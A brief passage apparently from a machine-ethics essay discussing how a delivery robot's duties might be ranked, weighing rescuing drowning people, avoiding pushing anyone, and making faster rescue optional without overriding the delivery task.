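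Dargasz comes closest to distinguishing the minimum from the best when proposing to split the duty to rescue in two. Rescuing people before they drown would rank above not pushing anyone, and rescuing them as quickly as possible would rank below it. The robot would then wait on the bridge rather than push someone, if it had time. But when nobody was in the way, it would still have a duty to be as quick as possible, and would have to leave its package to do so. To make a faster rescue optional, the designer would need a kind of rule that recommends an act without taking control from the delivery task.
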